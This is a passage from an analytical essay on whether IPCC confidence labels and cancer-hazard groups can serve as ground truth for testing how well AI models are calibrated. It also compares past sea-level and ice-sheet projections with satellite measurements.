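Part of the gap arises because the upper ends of the ranges are different percentiles. Where they could, Garner and colleagues used a study's 95th percentile as its upper estimate. The top of the Fifth Assessment's "likely" range is closer to the 83rd percentile. For the highest emissions, that range was 0.52 to 0.98 m. If we treat it as the middle 66% of a normal distribution, the mean is 0.75 m and the standard deviation is 0.23/0.954, or about 0.24 m. The 95th percentile is then 0.75 + 1.645 × 0.24, or about 1.15 m. A study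 with the same distribution as the IPCC's would therefore have an upper estimate 17 cm higher if it reported the 95th percentile.

This can't account for estimates above two metres. Garner and colleagues suggest that the models the IPCC relied on most may respond too weakly to changes in the ice sheets, and that large groups of authors may lean toward conservative outcomes. They also note that coastal planners, who need to know about unlikely disasters, don't help write the reports.

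The database supports the charge that the IPCC's headline ranges leave out bad outcomes that other researchers consider possible. Some of these outcomes do appear in the reports' text. The Fifth Assessment says that unstable Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre to sea-level rise, but leaves this out of the range because its likelihood could not be reliably quantified. The central estimates were fairly consistent, so the database offers little support for the idea that the IPCC's best estimates were too low. It also compares projections only with other projections, and some of the very high ones may turn out to be wrong.

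### The direction of new findings

If an estimate is unbiased, nobody should be able to predict which way new evidence will move it on average. Let *μ*ₜ be today's best estimate and *μ*ₜ₊₁ the estimate after the next study. Then

E[*μ*ₜ₊₁ | what is known at time *t*] = *μ*ₜ.

A long run of findings that things are worse than expected would therefore suggest that the earlier estimates were too low.

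Freudenburg and Muselli collected reports of new scientific findings on climate change from four large US newspapers, covering the two coldest and two hottest months of each year from 1998 to 2002 and of 2008. Of the 137 articles, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than scientists had thought, 15 that they were about as expected, and 5 that they were less bad.

Much of this imbalance could come from how journals and reporters select studies. Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that both prefer surprises, which would reduce the number of "as expected" articles. Explaining why bad surprises outnumbered good ones by 23 to 1 also requires assuming that editors prefer bad news, which is easy to believe. Freudenburg and Muselli reply that these newspapers had a record of overstating doubts about climate science, so they should have welcomed reassuring findings. This reply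 is weaker because, as they also explain, specialist science reporters wrote this kind of article, under different norms from those of the political coverage.

They also counted articles without measuring how far each finding moved an estimate. Many small upward revisions and a few large downward ones could cancel out. The count is a reason to suspect the consensus was too mild, but it can't show by how much or which IPCC statements were affected.

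### Reticence or missing knowledge

Many climate scientists dispute the broader claim that their field underestimated climate change. In 2019 the *New York Times* published an opinion piece by Eugene Linden called "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", which relied partly on an essay attributing underestimates to a "perceived need for consensus". The fact-checking site Science Feedback asked researchers to review the piece and published their comments in *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that warming had gone essentially as projected. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, thought Linden had picked out the underestimates and ignored the projections that were right or too high. One of her examples was a 1979 guess by Hansen and others of about 3 °C of warming by 2035, which now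 looks far too high.

Kerr's complaint about selection also applies to Brysse and colleagues, though less strongly. They used the available retrospective studies and acknowledged that these covered a small share of all projections. But researchers may be more likely to look back at a projection when it has visibly failed. A fairer test would list an assessment's projections in advance and check every one.

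Berg did agree that polar ice had melted faster than scientists first predicted. He said their predictions were "very cautious" because they knew so little about ice sheets at the time. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia judged the science in Linden's piece largely accurate but denied that the IPCC's projections were intentionally low. She wrote that researchers were still discovering processes that matter to the ice, and that adding each one to the models could change the projected sea level rise.

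On this view, projections come out too low because the models lack some of the physics. For example, thawing permafrost could release large amounts of greenhouse gas, and no IPCC projection had included this when Brysse and colleagues wrote. But missing processes can also make a projection too high. Berg thinks the omission of aerosols is one reason the 1990 projections showed too much warming. Omissions due to ignorance would cause errors in both directions, depending on what was missing, whereas reticent authors would leave out alarming processes more readily than reassuring ones. The known omissions are too few to show which pattern is real.

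The two explanations can also work together. Leaving a poorly understood process out of a headline number is a choice, and readers may take the result for a full estimate. Brysse and colleagues make this argument about the Fourth Assessment's treatment of West Antarctic ice, although several of the assessment's authors told them that this treatment was the best judgement possible at the time.

### Evidence about the confidence levels

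Very little of this evidence concerns the labels that AI benchmarks use. Brysse and colleagues come closest when they discuss statistical errors. Scientists can accept an effect that isn't real (a Type 1 error) or miss one that is (a Type 2 error). They guard mainly against the first error when they demand 95% or 99% confidence. Suppose a panel called a finding established only if it had at least a 95% chance of being true. The panel would treat a finding with an 85% chance as unproven, and a model that gave it high confidence might be better calibrated than the panel. But Brysse and colleagues note that the IPCC treats uncertainty with more nuance than this, and they did not check its confidence levels against later research.

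The thesis also concerns only alarming findings. If it is right, authors would express too little confidence in these findings, but the right amount or even too much in reassuring ones. A model that is more confident than the label on both kinds of finding would still be overconfident on the reassuring ones. A benchmark would have to sort its statements by how alarming they are to show whether a model follows this pattern.

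The only case that Brysse and colleagues discuss in detail with regard to ratings doesn't show excessive caution. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to an increase in intense tropical storms. Three years later, ten experts with a wide range of views found it uncertain whether past changes in such storms exceeded natural variability. In a 2012 special report, the IPCC had only "low confidence" in a human contribution. The two ratings use different scales, so they are hard to compare exactly. But the IPCC became less sure of an alarming claim, and its first rating seems, if anything, to have been too high.

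One confidence rating in the history that Garner and colleagues trace could turn out to be too low. Semi-empirical models project sea level from its past relationship with temperature, and studies published between the Fourth and Fifth Assessments used them to project rises of up to 2.05 m by 2100. The Fifth Assessment assigned these projections low confidence, so a language model that answered "medium" would have counted as overconfident. Whether that judgment was fair depends on whether the past relationship still holds as the great ice sheets lose more ice, which nobody knew at the time.

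## The case that confidence labels do not measure the chance of being right

Supporters of label-based tests and critics of cautious assessments tend to treat a confidence level as an estimate of how likely a finding is to be true. If the levels measure something else, a model can disagree with them without being either too sure or not sure enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the statements turn out true, so a test of it needs probabilities.
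2. An IPCC confidence level rates the evidence for a finding and the agreement about it.
3. The IPCC's current guidance doesn't define how often findings at each level should turn out true.
4. A difference between a model's probability and an IPCC confidence level is therefore not, by itself, miscalibration.

The first premise is true by definition, and the other two come from the 2010 guidance. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that an IPCC confidence level is not "statistical confidence". Two author teams can choose different levels for the same evidence and agreement, so it would be hard to assign a fixed success rate to each level.

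### Probability and the weight of evidence

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about two treatments except their results so far. The first has worked for both of the two patients who tried it, and the second has worked for 299 of 398. If the doctor began by considering every success rate equally plausible, the chance that a treatment will work for the next patient is

(successes + 1) / (patients + 2).

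That gives 3/4 for the first treatment and 300/400 for the second, so the chance is 75% for both. But if the next patient doesn't improve, the estimate for the first falls to 3/5, or 60%, while the estimate for the second falls only to 300/401, or 74.8%. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its "weight". A model that gave 75% for both treatments would be right, and so would an expert panel that had much more confidence in the second figure.

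A claim can be probable even when the evidence for it is thin. Suppose biologists discover a frog that lives only near the top of one tropical mountain. Nobody has studied how it copes with heat, but similar frogs elsewhere have lost habitat as their mountains warmed. A biologist might see an 85% chance that its range will shrink, while an assessment could reasonably rate the same finding "low confidence" because it has no study of the species to cite.

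The probability of a claim can also be close to 50% after exhaustive study. Records of many millions of births show that the next baby born in a large hospital has about a 51% chance of being a boy. In IPCC language, a boy is "about as likely as not (high confidence)". The high confidence refers to the 51% estimate, and it would be a mistake to think it means the baby will probably be a boy.

The second example works only because the sentence includes a probability. No careful author would write "the next baby will be a boy (high confidence)". When a sentence states that something is so, a rating of "high" suggests that the authors think it is probably true. The argument is therefore weaker for the top two levels than for the lower ones, where the authors may doubt the claim or may just have few studies of it. *ClimateX* found overconfidence mostly on statements rated "low" and "medium",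 and those ratings don't rule out a high probability that a statement is true.

### When the levels had numbers

The third premise is true of the current guidance but not of the version before it. For the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, the IPCC (2005) gave authors this scale:

| Confidence level | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 out of 10 |
| High | About 8 out of 10 |
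| Medium | About 5 out of 10 |
| Low | About 2 out of 10 |
| Very low | Less than 1 out of 10 |

On this scale, a model that gave a "medium" finding an 85% chance of being true would have disagreed with the IPCC about that probability. "Low confidence" meant that the authors thought a statement was probably false, but under the 2010 rules it can mean that hardly anyone has studied the question.

Even in 2005, IPCC authors could choose a separate scale for evidence and agreement when they had no basis for numbers. O'Reilly's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme describes how the InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, compared the three working groups' practices and recommended that all of them adopt Working Group III's scale of evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues then kept the five confidence levels but dropped their numbers.

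Anyone who learned the scale from the 2007 reports had good reason to think that "high confidence" still meant about 80%. Language models may have the same problem, since their training text can include both the old and current definitions. Explaining the current definition in the prompt would help, but that definition doesn't assign a probability to each level.

### How IPCC authors understand the levels

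Authors may not use the confidence levels as the guidance intends. In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed people working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports online. Of the 346 experts who followed the survey link, many skipped questions and 47% did not give their discipline. The researchers first asked how well they knew the guidance and how often they followed it.

| Discipline | Familiar or very familiar with the guidance | Follow it always or very frequently |
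|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the 81% figure represents 13 people. The results also probably overstate how closely IPCC authors follow the guidance, because authors who care about uncertainty language had more reason to take part. Even so, about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers said they did not follow it very frequently. These disciplines matter most for the volumes on impacts and mitigation. A benchmark that pools all three volumes, as *ClimateX* does, probably mixes labels from authors who followed the guidance and authors who often didn't.

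Kause and colleagues then showed the experts seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement and asked what confidence level they would assign to each. Stronger evidence and higher agreement both raised the ratings, as they should. Evidence had slightly more influence, although the guidance doesn't tell authors to give it more weight. Agreement had a larger effect when the evidence was robust.

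The experts departed from the guidance most clearly when both evidence and agreement were low. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to assign a confidence level in that case and to report the grades for evidence and agreement instead. Only 12% of the experts declined to assign a level. If experts also assign levels in such cases when they write reports, some "low confidence" labels in those reports go against the guidance.

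The last part of the survey bears most directly on whether confidence is separate from probability. The experts read the terms "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with "high confidence" or "medium confidence", both on their own and in IPCC sentences. For each combination they gave the lowest and highest probability they thought it covered. "Medium confidence" made these ranges about 3.4 percentage points wider on average, and it moved both ends towards 50%. It also made the experts less likely to stay inside the official range:

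| Combination | Ranges that fell within the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The experts treated a "likely" outcome as less probable when the confidence was only medium. If they had kept the two scales apart, "likely" would have meant 66–100% at every confidence level. This is evidence against a strict version of the argument, because the people who write the labels don't fully separate confidence from probability.

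This evidence is limited, though, because the experts were interpreting labels rather than choosing them for findings they had assessed. The guidance also reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence, so authors are supposed to avoid half of the combinations. And these questions did not cover a finding labelled only "medium confidence", the kind of label *ClimateX* uses.

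Some experts objected to the scale itself. One wrote that evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement" and reported grading each one separately instead.

Janzwood's 2020 study found similar disagreement in interviews with 14 people, most of whom had helped write the special reports on land and on the ocean and ice. Most thought that each combination of evidence and agreement had a proper confidence level, which they could read off the grid. For example, they would convert limited evidence with high agreement into "medium". Two thought that a confidence level also expressed the authors' willingness to stand behind the finding. In their view, two teams could agree completely about the literature and still choose different levels because one was more willing to vouch for the result.

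The interviewees also disagreed about how confidence relates to likelihood. Most kept the two scales apart, but one thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust. Another said the authors had enough data to use likelihood terms for projections of glacier loss but chose "medium confidence" because the models were relatively simple. The interviewee admitted that the team had not done this consistently. In this case, the label reflects the quality of the models rather than the chance that the glaciers will shrink by the projected amount.

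Janzwood also counted the uncertainty terms in those two reports and in the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the 2018 report's summary, 94% in the land report's and 98.5% in the ocean report's. One chapter of the 2018 report contained 71% of the likelihood terms in that report's chapters. It also had 42% of the report's authors with experience in Working Group I, which relies heavily on numerical models. Whether a finding gets a probability or a confidence level therefore seems to depend on who writes the chapter as well as on what scientists know.

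Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so physical scientists may understand the scales differently. Time pressure could also explain some of the inconsistency. Some teams wrote their sections first and added the uncertainty terms later, and several interviewees blamed short deadlines for careless use of the terms.

### Philosophers on the two scales

In *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, the philosopher Wüthrich (2016) distinguishes two ways to make sense of the IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms. On the first, both express the same thing, and authors use confidence levels when they lack numbers. "Very high confidence" would then mean roughly the same as "very likely", and it would be fair to compare an AI model's probabilities with the confidence labels. On the second, a likelihood term gives the result of a statistical study or a climate model, and a confidence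 level gives the authors' own judgment of the finding. Wüthrich thinks the second reading fits most cases.

The argument is still open to objection on the second reading. The 2010 guidance describes the levels as "confidence in the validity of a finding", and judging whether a finding is valid seems very close to judging whether it is true. Many statisticians would go further and define probability as a person's degree of belief in a claim. On that view, the IPCC can decline to put numbers on its confidence, but its confidence that a claim is true is still a probability. The best reply is that the levels rate how well a claim is supported, which can differ from how strongly it is believed, as with the mountain frog.

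Helgeson, Bradley and Hill made this idea precise in a 2018 proposal. They started from a puzzle about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Fifth Assessment rated it "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" to be above 6 °C, with medium confidence. But the first statement already limits the chance of more than 6 °C, because a chance of at least 66% for 1.5 to 4.5 °C leaves at most about a third for everything else. So the report seems to assign both high and medium confidence to statements about the same outcome.

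Their solution is to attach confidence to the probability range instead of the outcome. The authors can have high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is below 33% and medium confidence that it is below 10%. More formally, let *S*ₘ be the set of probability distributions that the authors consider when they require medium confidence, and *S*ₕ the larger set when they require high confidence. For an outcome *x*, the stated range at each level is

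[min *P*(*x*), max *P*(*x*)], taken over all *P* in *S*ₘ or *S*ₕ.

Because *S*ₕ contains everything in *S*ₘ, the range at high confidence is at least as wide as the range at medium confidence. The same evidence can support a vague statement with high confidence or a precise one with medium confidence.

On this account, nobody can say what probability "medium confidence" stands for without knowing which range it qualifies, and most of the labels in AI tests don't come with a range. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill also point out that the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. The research behind that range grew enormously over those years, and a confidence level can reflect this growth even when the probability has not changed.

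Their model is a proposal for how authors should use the scales, so it doesn't establish what past authors meant. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a reply to the proposal, argues that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently and that the results could mislead readers.

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, raises a problem even for likelihood terms. One of his examples is the Sixth Assessment's estimate of how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019, which draws on three studies:

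| Source | Warming caused by humans |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues | 0.89–1.17 °C |
| Gillett and colleagues | 0.92–1.30 °C |
| Haustein and colleagues | 0.94–1.22 °C |
| IPCC, "likely" range | 0.8–1.3 °C |

Each study gives a 90% interval, but the intervals mean different things. Ribes and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, so their interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given their data and starting assumptions. Gillett and colleagues used classical statistics. Over many repetitions, their method should produce intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time, but this doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 90% probability of containing it. The IPCC took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three intervals and called it "likely".

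The Fifth Assessment had treated an earlier estimate in much the same way. It combined two studies with 90% intervals, which would normally justify "very likely", but lowered the term to "likely" to allow for sources of error that the studies had not fully captured. Dethier concludes that a likelihood term is a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the method the report's authors consider best, and is neither a long-run frequency nor their degree of belief.

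That is a good reason to be careful about using likelihood terms in decisions, but they can still be scored. A weather forecaster might get a 70% chance of rain from a computer model, a hunch or an average of the two, and people could still count how often it rained. Similarly, the IPCC has not defined how often findings with "medium" confidence should turn out true, but they do turn out true at some rate, which researchers could try to measure.

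### The cancer-hazard groups

The same problem arises with the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), whose classifications Lacombe and colleagues used for their second test of AI calibration. IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, places substances and exposures in four groups:

| Group | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
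| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans |

IARC's groups grade only the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, so they don't indicate how many cancers it causes at the doses people encounter. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous. IARC also states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning and only mark different strengths of evidence.

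Group 3, "not classifiable," is the hardest IARC group to interpret as a probability. IARC uses it mainly when the evidence is inadequate, and warns that it is not a finding of safety. Placing a compound in Group 3 therefore doesn't imply a low probability that it is carcinogenic. A chemist could agree that an untested compound belongs there and still think it has a 40% chance of being carcinogenic because its structure resembles that of known carcinogens.

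Substances can also end up in Group 3 for different reasons. In 1991 IARC classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic because of a suspected link with bladder cancer. In 2016 it moved coffee to Group 3 after reviewing more than 1,000 studies. Other substances are in the same group because hardly anyone has tested them.

To count how often a model overrates a substance, a test has to rank the groups, with Group 3 at the bottom. That ranking is reasonable for the evidence that something causes cancer, but a model that called the chemist's compound "possibly carcinogenic" would count as overconfident even if 40% was an excellent estimate. This could affect the results a lot, because about half of the substances and exposures that IARC has classified are in Group 3.

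### Do such ratings predict which findings last?

The main objection to this argument is that people use these ratings to decide what to rely on. A coastal planner with one finding rated "high" and another rated "medium" wants to know which is more likely to hold up. It is hard to see why officials should read the ratings if they don't help with that. If they do, each level has a success rate that researchers could measure and compare with a model's probabilities, whether or not the IPCC has defined one.

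Medical researchers have tested this with a similar rating scale, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which many health organisations use to rate evidence about treatments. Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues explain in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates* that its grades express how confident researchers are that an estimate is close to the true effect. An estimate with a high grade should therefore change little as new studies appear.

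In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested whether grades predict how well estimates hold up as evidence accumulates. They studied the version of GRADE that US Evidence-based Practice Centers use. They started with 37 reports from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, in which the evidence had eventually earned a high grade. They then reconstructed the evidence available at earlier stages, producing 160 smaller collections of studies. Researchers graded 17 of these as high, 68 as moderate, 51 as low and 24 as insufficient. They treated the final, high-grade estimate as the truth and checked whether each earlier estimate had been close to it.

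GRADE doesn't define a success rate for each grade either, so the team took the expected rates from a survey of people who write and use systematic reviews. Respondents estimated how likely an estimate at each grade was to remain stable. Only estimates graded "moderate" remained stable about as often as respondents expected. Many of the "low" and "insufficient" grades seemed too strict, because those estimates remained stable more often than expected.

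The grades were also poor at separating estimates that remained stable from those that changed. Gartlehner and colleagues measured this with the C-index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate had a higher grade than a randomly chosen one that changed, with ties counting as half. A perfect scale would score 1, and a coin toss would score 0.5. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how the team defined stability. The 95% confidence intervals started at 0.47 and 0.50, so the grades may have been no better than chance. Agreement between the people assigning the grades was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and this alone would make the grades worse predictors.

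The design probably made the low grades look stricter than they were, because the sample included only questions on which researchers eventually gathered strong evidence. Suppose half of all low-grade estimates concern such questions, and 70% of these estimates remain stable, compared with 30% of the others. The true success rate for low grades is then 50%, but a study with this design would find 70%. The design also favoured the higher grades, which tend to go to larger collections of studies. The final estimates included the earlier studies, so an early collection that already contained most of the evidence was bound to be close to the final result. Even with this advantage, the higher grades predicted stability poorly.

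This result is a reason not to assume that expert ratings of evidence predict which findings last, but it doesn't apply directly to the IPCC. GRADE rates estimates of effect size, and these can change a good deal even if the treatment still works. Many IPCC findings state only that something is happening or in which direction it is changing, and such statements can remain true even if the estimated numbers change a lot.

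Physicists state their uncertainty as numbers, so it can be checked against later measurements. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, far more precise values. The later values fell outside the physicists' error bars much more often than they should have. The physicists were overconfident, probably because they underestimated systematic errors, which affect every measurement in an experiment in the same way.

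In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and settled on 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458 km/s, so he was wrong by about four times his stated margin. His case shows that a review can be overconfident when it averages many careful studies that share an error. An AI system that had given Birge's figure a wider margin would have been better calibrated, but it would have looked underconfident compared with the best assessment of the time.

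The low GRADE ratings in medicine understated the reliability of the estimates, while the physicists' error bars were too narrow and so overstated it. Neither result can show whether the IPCC's labels are wrong, or in which direction.

None of the studies of IPCC language described above scored the labels this way. Kause and colleagues asked authors how they interpret the terms, and Janzwood examined how authors use them, but neither checked how many labelled findings proved correct. The labels from the Fourth Assessment would be a natural place to start, at least where authors used the numerical scale. About 40 of 50 independent findings rated "high" should have proved correct, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 2.8, as should about 25 of 50 rated "medium", with a standard deviation of 3.5. If 45 in each group had proved correct, both levels would have been too low, and the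 difference between them would not have helped readers decide which findings to trust.

Such a result would also undermine the more modest use of labels, which requires only that a model be more confident in findings with higher ratings. A model that ranked findings the way the IPCC did would still have shown that it could distinguish strong evidence from weak, but it would be no better at predicting which findings would last than a model that ignored the labels.

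## IPCC projections of ice sheets and sea level compared with measurements

Sea-level projections are easier to check than confidence levels because they give a number for each year, and satellites have measured sea level since 1993. The 2007 comparison by Rahmstorf and colleagues covered the Third Assessment's projections of total sea level. Later comparisons cover thirty years of the Second Assessment's projections and the first ten to sixteen years of the Fifth's, and some check the ice sheets separately.

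### How to check a projection

Each sea level projection assumes a particular path of emissions. A fair test uses the scenario closest to actual emissions, so that a wrong assumption about emissions isn't counted as an error in the physics. For the Fifth Assessment, the choice of scenario has made almost no difference so far. Wang, Church and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, calculated that the Fifth Assessment's scenarios implied a sea level rise for 2007–2018 of 3.9 mm a year under low emissions, 3.8 under medium and 3.9 under high. Oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that the scenarios don't separate clearly before the early 2030s.

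The projections and measurements also have to use the same baseline. The Fifth Assessment Report projects sea-level rise relative to the 1986–2005 average. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, kept that baseline, so their comparison includes any gap that opened before 2007. Slater, Hogg and Mottram (2020), in *Ice-sheet losses track high-end sea-level rise projections*, instead shifted the projections to match the satellite record in 2007, so their comparison tests only the projected changes after that year.

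The categories also have to match, because the Fifth Assessment counted the small glaciers around the edge of Greenland with the world's other glaciers, whereas the Sixth counted them with the ice sheet. These small glaciers add about 0.1 mm a year to sea level, and Slangen and colleagues moved this amount from one category to the other before making their comparison.

Natural swings are harder to deal with. El Niño and its opposite, La Niña, change how much water the land holds, which can raise or lower the whole ocean for a while. The projections average up to 21 climate models, so most of these swings cancel out in them, but the real ocean has only one history. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of the swings and removed it. In simplified form, they fitted

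*h*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² + *d*·*E*(*t*) + *e*·*P*(*t*) + remainder,

where *h* is sea level and *E* and *P* are indices of two natural cycles in the Pacific. The rate of rise at time zero is *b*, and the acceleration is 2*c*. This helps, but a record of about a decade still leaves a wide margin of error.

An outcome can miss the centre of a projected range and still fall inside it. The Fifth Assessment Report called the range covering 5–95% of its model results only "likely", meaning about a two-thirds chance, because the models might share some errors. About one outcome in three could therefore fall outside the range without showing that the projections were wrong. The report also gave these projections medium confidence.

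### Why ice sheets are hard to model

Antarctica holds enough ice to raise sea level by 58 m and Greenland enough for 7 m, so a small percentage error in either matters. Both gain ice from snowfall and lose it when surface meltwater runs off and when glaciers carry ice to the coast, where it breaks off as icebergs or melts in the sea.

Glacier flow is the harder of these to model. Many Antarctic glaciers end in floating ice shelves, which hold back the ice behind them. Warm seawater melts the shelves from below, and as they thin or collapse, the glaciers speed up. A model therefore needs to represent water in the cavities under the shelves, but global climate models divide the ocean into cells too large for this.

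When the Fifth Assessment came out in 2013, few models could simulate how icebergs break off and how glaciers respond. The report used simplified formulas for selected glaciers and scaled up the results. In the ice models it relied on, the ocean and atmosphere could affect the ice, but the ice could not affect them. The Fourth Assessment had left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level range.

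A few days of unusual weather can melt a great deal of Greenland's surface ice, but the Fifth Assessment's projections used annual temperatures, which smooth out such events. Modellers also had little data to test their models against. According to EGU's *sea level will rise faster than previously thought*, there were practically no data on how fast Antarctica was melting before satellites covered it.

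Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues (2026) have since extended that record to 2023 in *Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets from the 1970s*. The European Space Agency (ESA), which supported the work, reports in *Polar ice loss is driven by faster-flowing glaciers* that the two ice sheets have lost about 11 trillion tonnes of ice since the 1970s, enough to raise the sea by more than 3 cm, and that faster-flowing glaciers account for 84% of the loss. Greenland has now lost more ice than it gained for 30 years in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2026).

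### The 1996 projection after thirty years

In the longest check, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their co-authors compared the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 1996 Second Assessment with the satellite record. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's most likely value for the next 30 years was a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm.

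For both results to hold, other errors must have offset the one in the ice. The error in the total is the sum of the errors in its parts:

error in total = error in ice sheets + error in everything else

−1 cm ≈ (−2 cm or worse) + (+1 cm or more)

The 1996 report must therefore have overestimated the other contributions, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, by a total of at least 1 cm. ESA's *Ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica* (2023) puts the ice sheets' contribution between 1992 and 2020 at 21 mm. If the 1996 projection for the ice sheets was too low by more than 2 cm, it included almost no contribution from them over those decades. At the time, scientists knew little about how a warming ocean could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and ice has also flowed from Greenland into the sea faster than they expected.

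How well the errors cancelled depends on the figure for the measured rise. PreventionWeb's *The rate of global sea level rise doubled* gives 111 mm from 1993 to the end of 2023, not 9 cm. It also gives a rate that climbed from about 2.1 to 4.5 mm a year, and a steady climb between those rates over 31 years would add up to

(2.1 + 4.5)/2 × 31 ≈ 102 mm.

If sea level rose 10 cm, the projection was about 2 cm too low, and the ice sheets could explain nearly all of the error. If it rose 11 cm, the projection was 3 cm too low, and the other contributions may have been underestimated too. The projection was "spot on" only if the lowest of the three figures is right. The evidence that it underestimated ice loss is much stronger than the evidence that it got the total right.

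This comparison uses a single most likely value, so it tests the centre of the projection but not its range. It also can't test a confidence level, since the IPCC had no common scale for confidence until the Third Assessment.

### Ice-sheet losses from 2007 to 2017

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report projected sea level from 2007, and Slater and colleagues compared its ice-sheet projections with satellite measurements. Over ten years, the ice sheets raised sea level by 12.3 ± 2.3 mm. The IPCC's upper estimates (the 95th percentiles of the model results) ranged from 13.7 to 14.1 mm, depending on the scenario. The measured rate was 1.23 mm a year, 45% above the central estimate of 0.85 mm.

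The losses were therefore inside the IPCC's "likely" range but far from its centre. Even the distance from the centre is uncertain. If the published margins are standard errors, the gap between measured and central rates is

(1.23 − 0.85) / √(0.24² + 0.07²) ≈ 1.5

combined standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance.

Slater and colleagues also split the losses into surface changes and glacier flow. Positive numbers in the table raise sea level.

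| Part | Measured, mm a year | Closest Fifth Assessment estimate, mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland, surface | 0.46 ± 0.23 | Upper: 0.36 ± 0.06 |
| Greenland, flow | 0.26 ± 0.13 | Lower: 0.22 ± 0.04 |
| Antarctica, surface | 0.05 ± 0.13 | Upper: −0.02 ± 0.04 |
| Antarctica, flow | 0.46 ± 0.16 | Central: 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| Both ice sheets | 1.23 ± 0.24 | Upper: 1.39 ± 0.14 |

The largest under-prediction of ice loss in this decade was in the melting of Greenland's surface, which was 28% above even the upper estimate. Slater and colleagues attribute it to changes in atmospheric circulation that brought extreme melting in some summers. The usual explanation for under-predicted ice loss, that models miss the fast flow of glaciers into the sea, does not fit this decade. The contribution from Antarctic glaciers almost exactly matched the central projection, and that from Greenland's glaciers was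 near the bottom of the range. The errors in Greenland's projected surface melting and glacier flow therefore partly offset each other.

The decade included a few extreme summers and may not be typical. Slater and colleagues warn that large swings from year to year may not reflect the longer-term rate of loss, and recommend comparing projections with measurements over the full satellite record. Glacier flow caused about 59% of the loss in their data, compared with 84% of the loss since the 1970s according to ESA, so surface melting was unusually important in the years they studied.

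More recent measurements point the same way. A talk abstract from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, uses satellite measurements of gravity, which reveal changes in the mass of the ice. Greenland lost an average of 251 billion tonnes a year from 2002 to 2025 and Antarctica 101 billion. About 360 billion tonnes raise the sea by 1 mm, so together they added

(251 + 101)/360 ≈ 0.98 mm a year.

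That is closer to the Fifth Assessment's central estimate for 2007–2017 than to the 1.23 mm that Slater and colleagues measured. This isn't a proper test, because the period starts five years before the projection does and the error margins are wide, especially for Antarctica. The end date also matters. Greenland's losses slowed after 2012, when a run of colder summers reduced melting, and Antarctica's paused between 2019 and 2024, so the same projection could look quite different when compared with measurements up to 2012 than with measurements up to 2024.

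Slangen and colleagues reached a different conclusion for nearly the same years, finding that both Greenland and Antarctica were close to the centre of the Fifth Assessment's projections for 2007–2018. Part of the disagreement may come from Greenland's small outlying glaciers. Slater and colleagues describe no adjustment for these glaciers, and their satellite estimates come from the same long-running project as those of Otosaka and colleagues. The newer version includes the glaciers, according to *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances*. If the older version did too, removing 0.1 mm a year would lower the measured rate to 1.13 mm a year and the excess over the central estimate from 45% to 33%.

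The rest of the difference could come from the baselines or the choice of measurements. Slangen and colleagues used the Sixth Assessment's observations and kept the projections on their original baseline. Either way, the Fifth Assessment's central estimate for the ice sheets was between about right and moderately too low, and the measurements fell within its projected range.

### Total sea level since 2007

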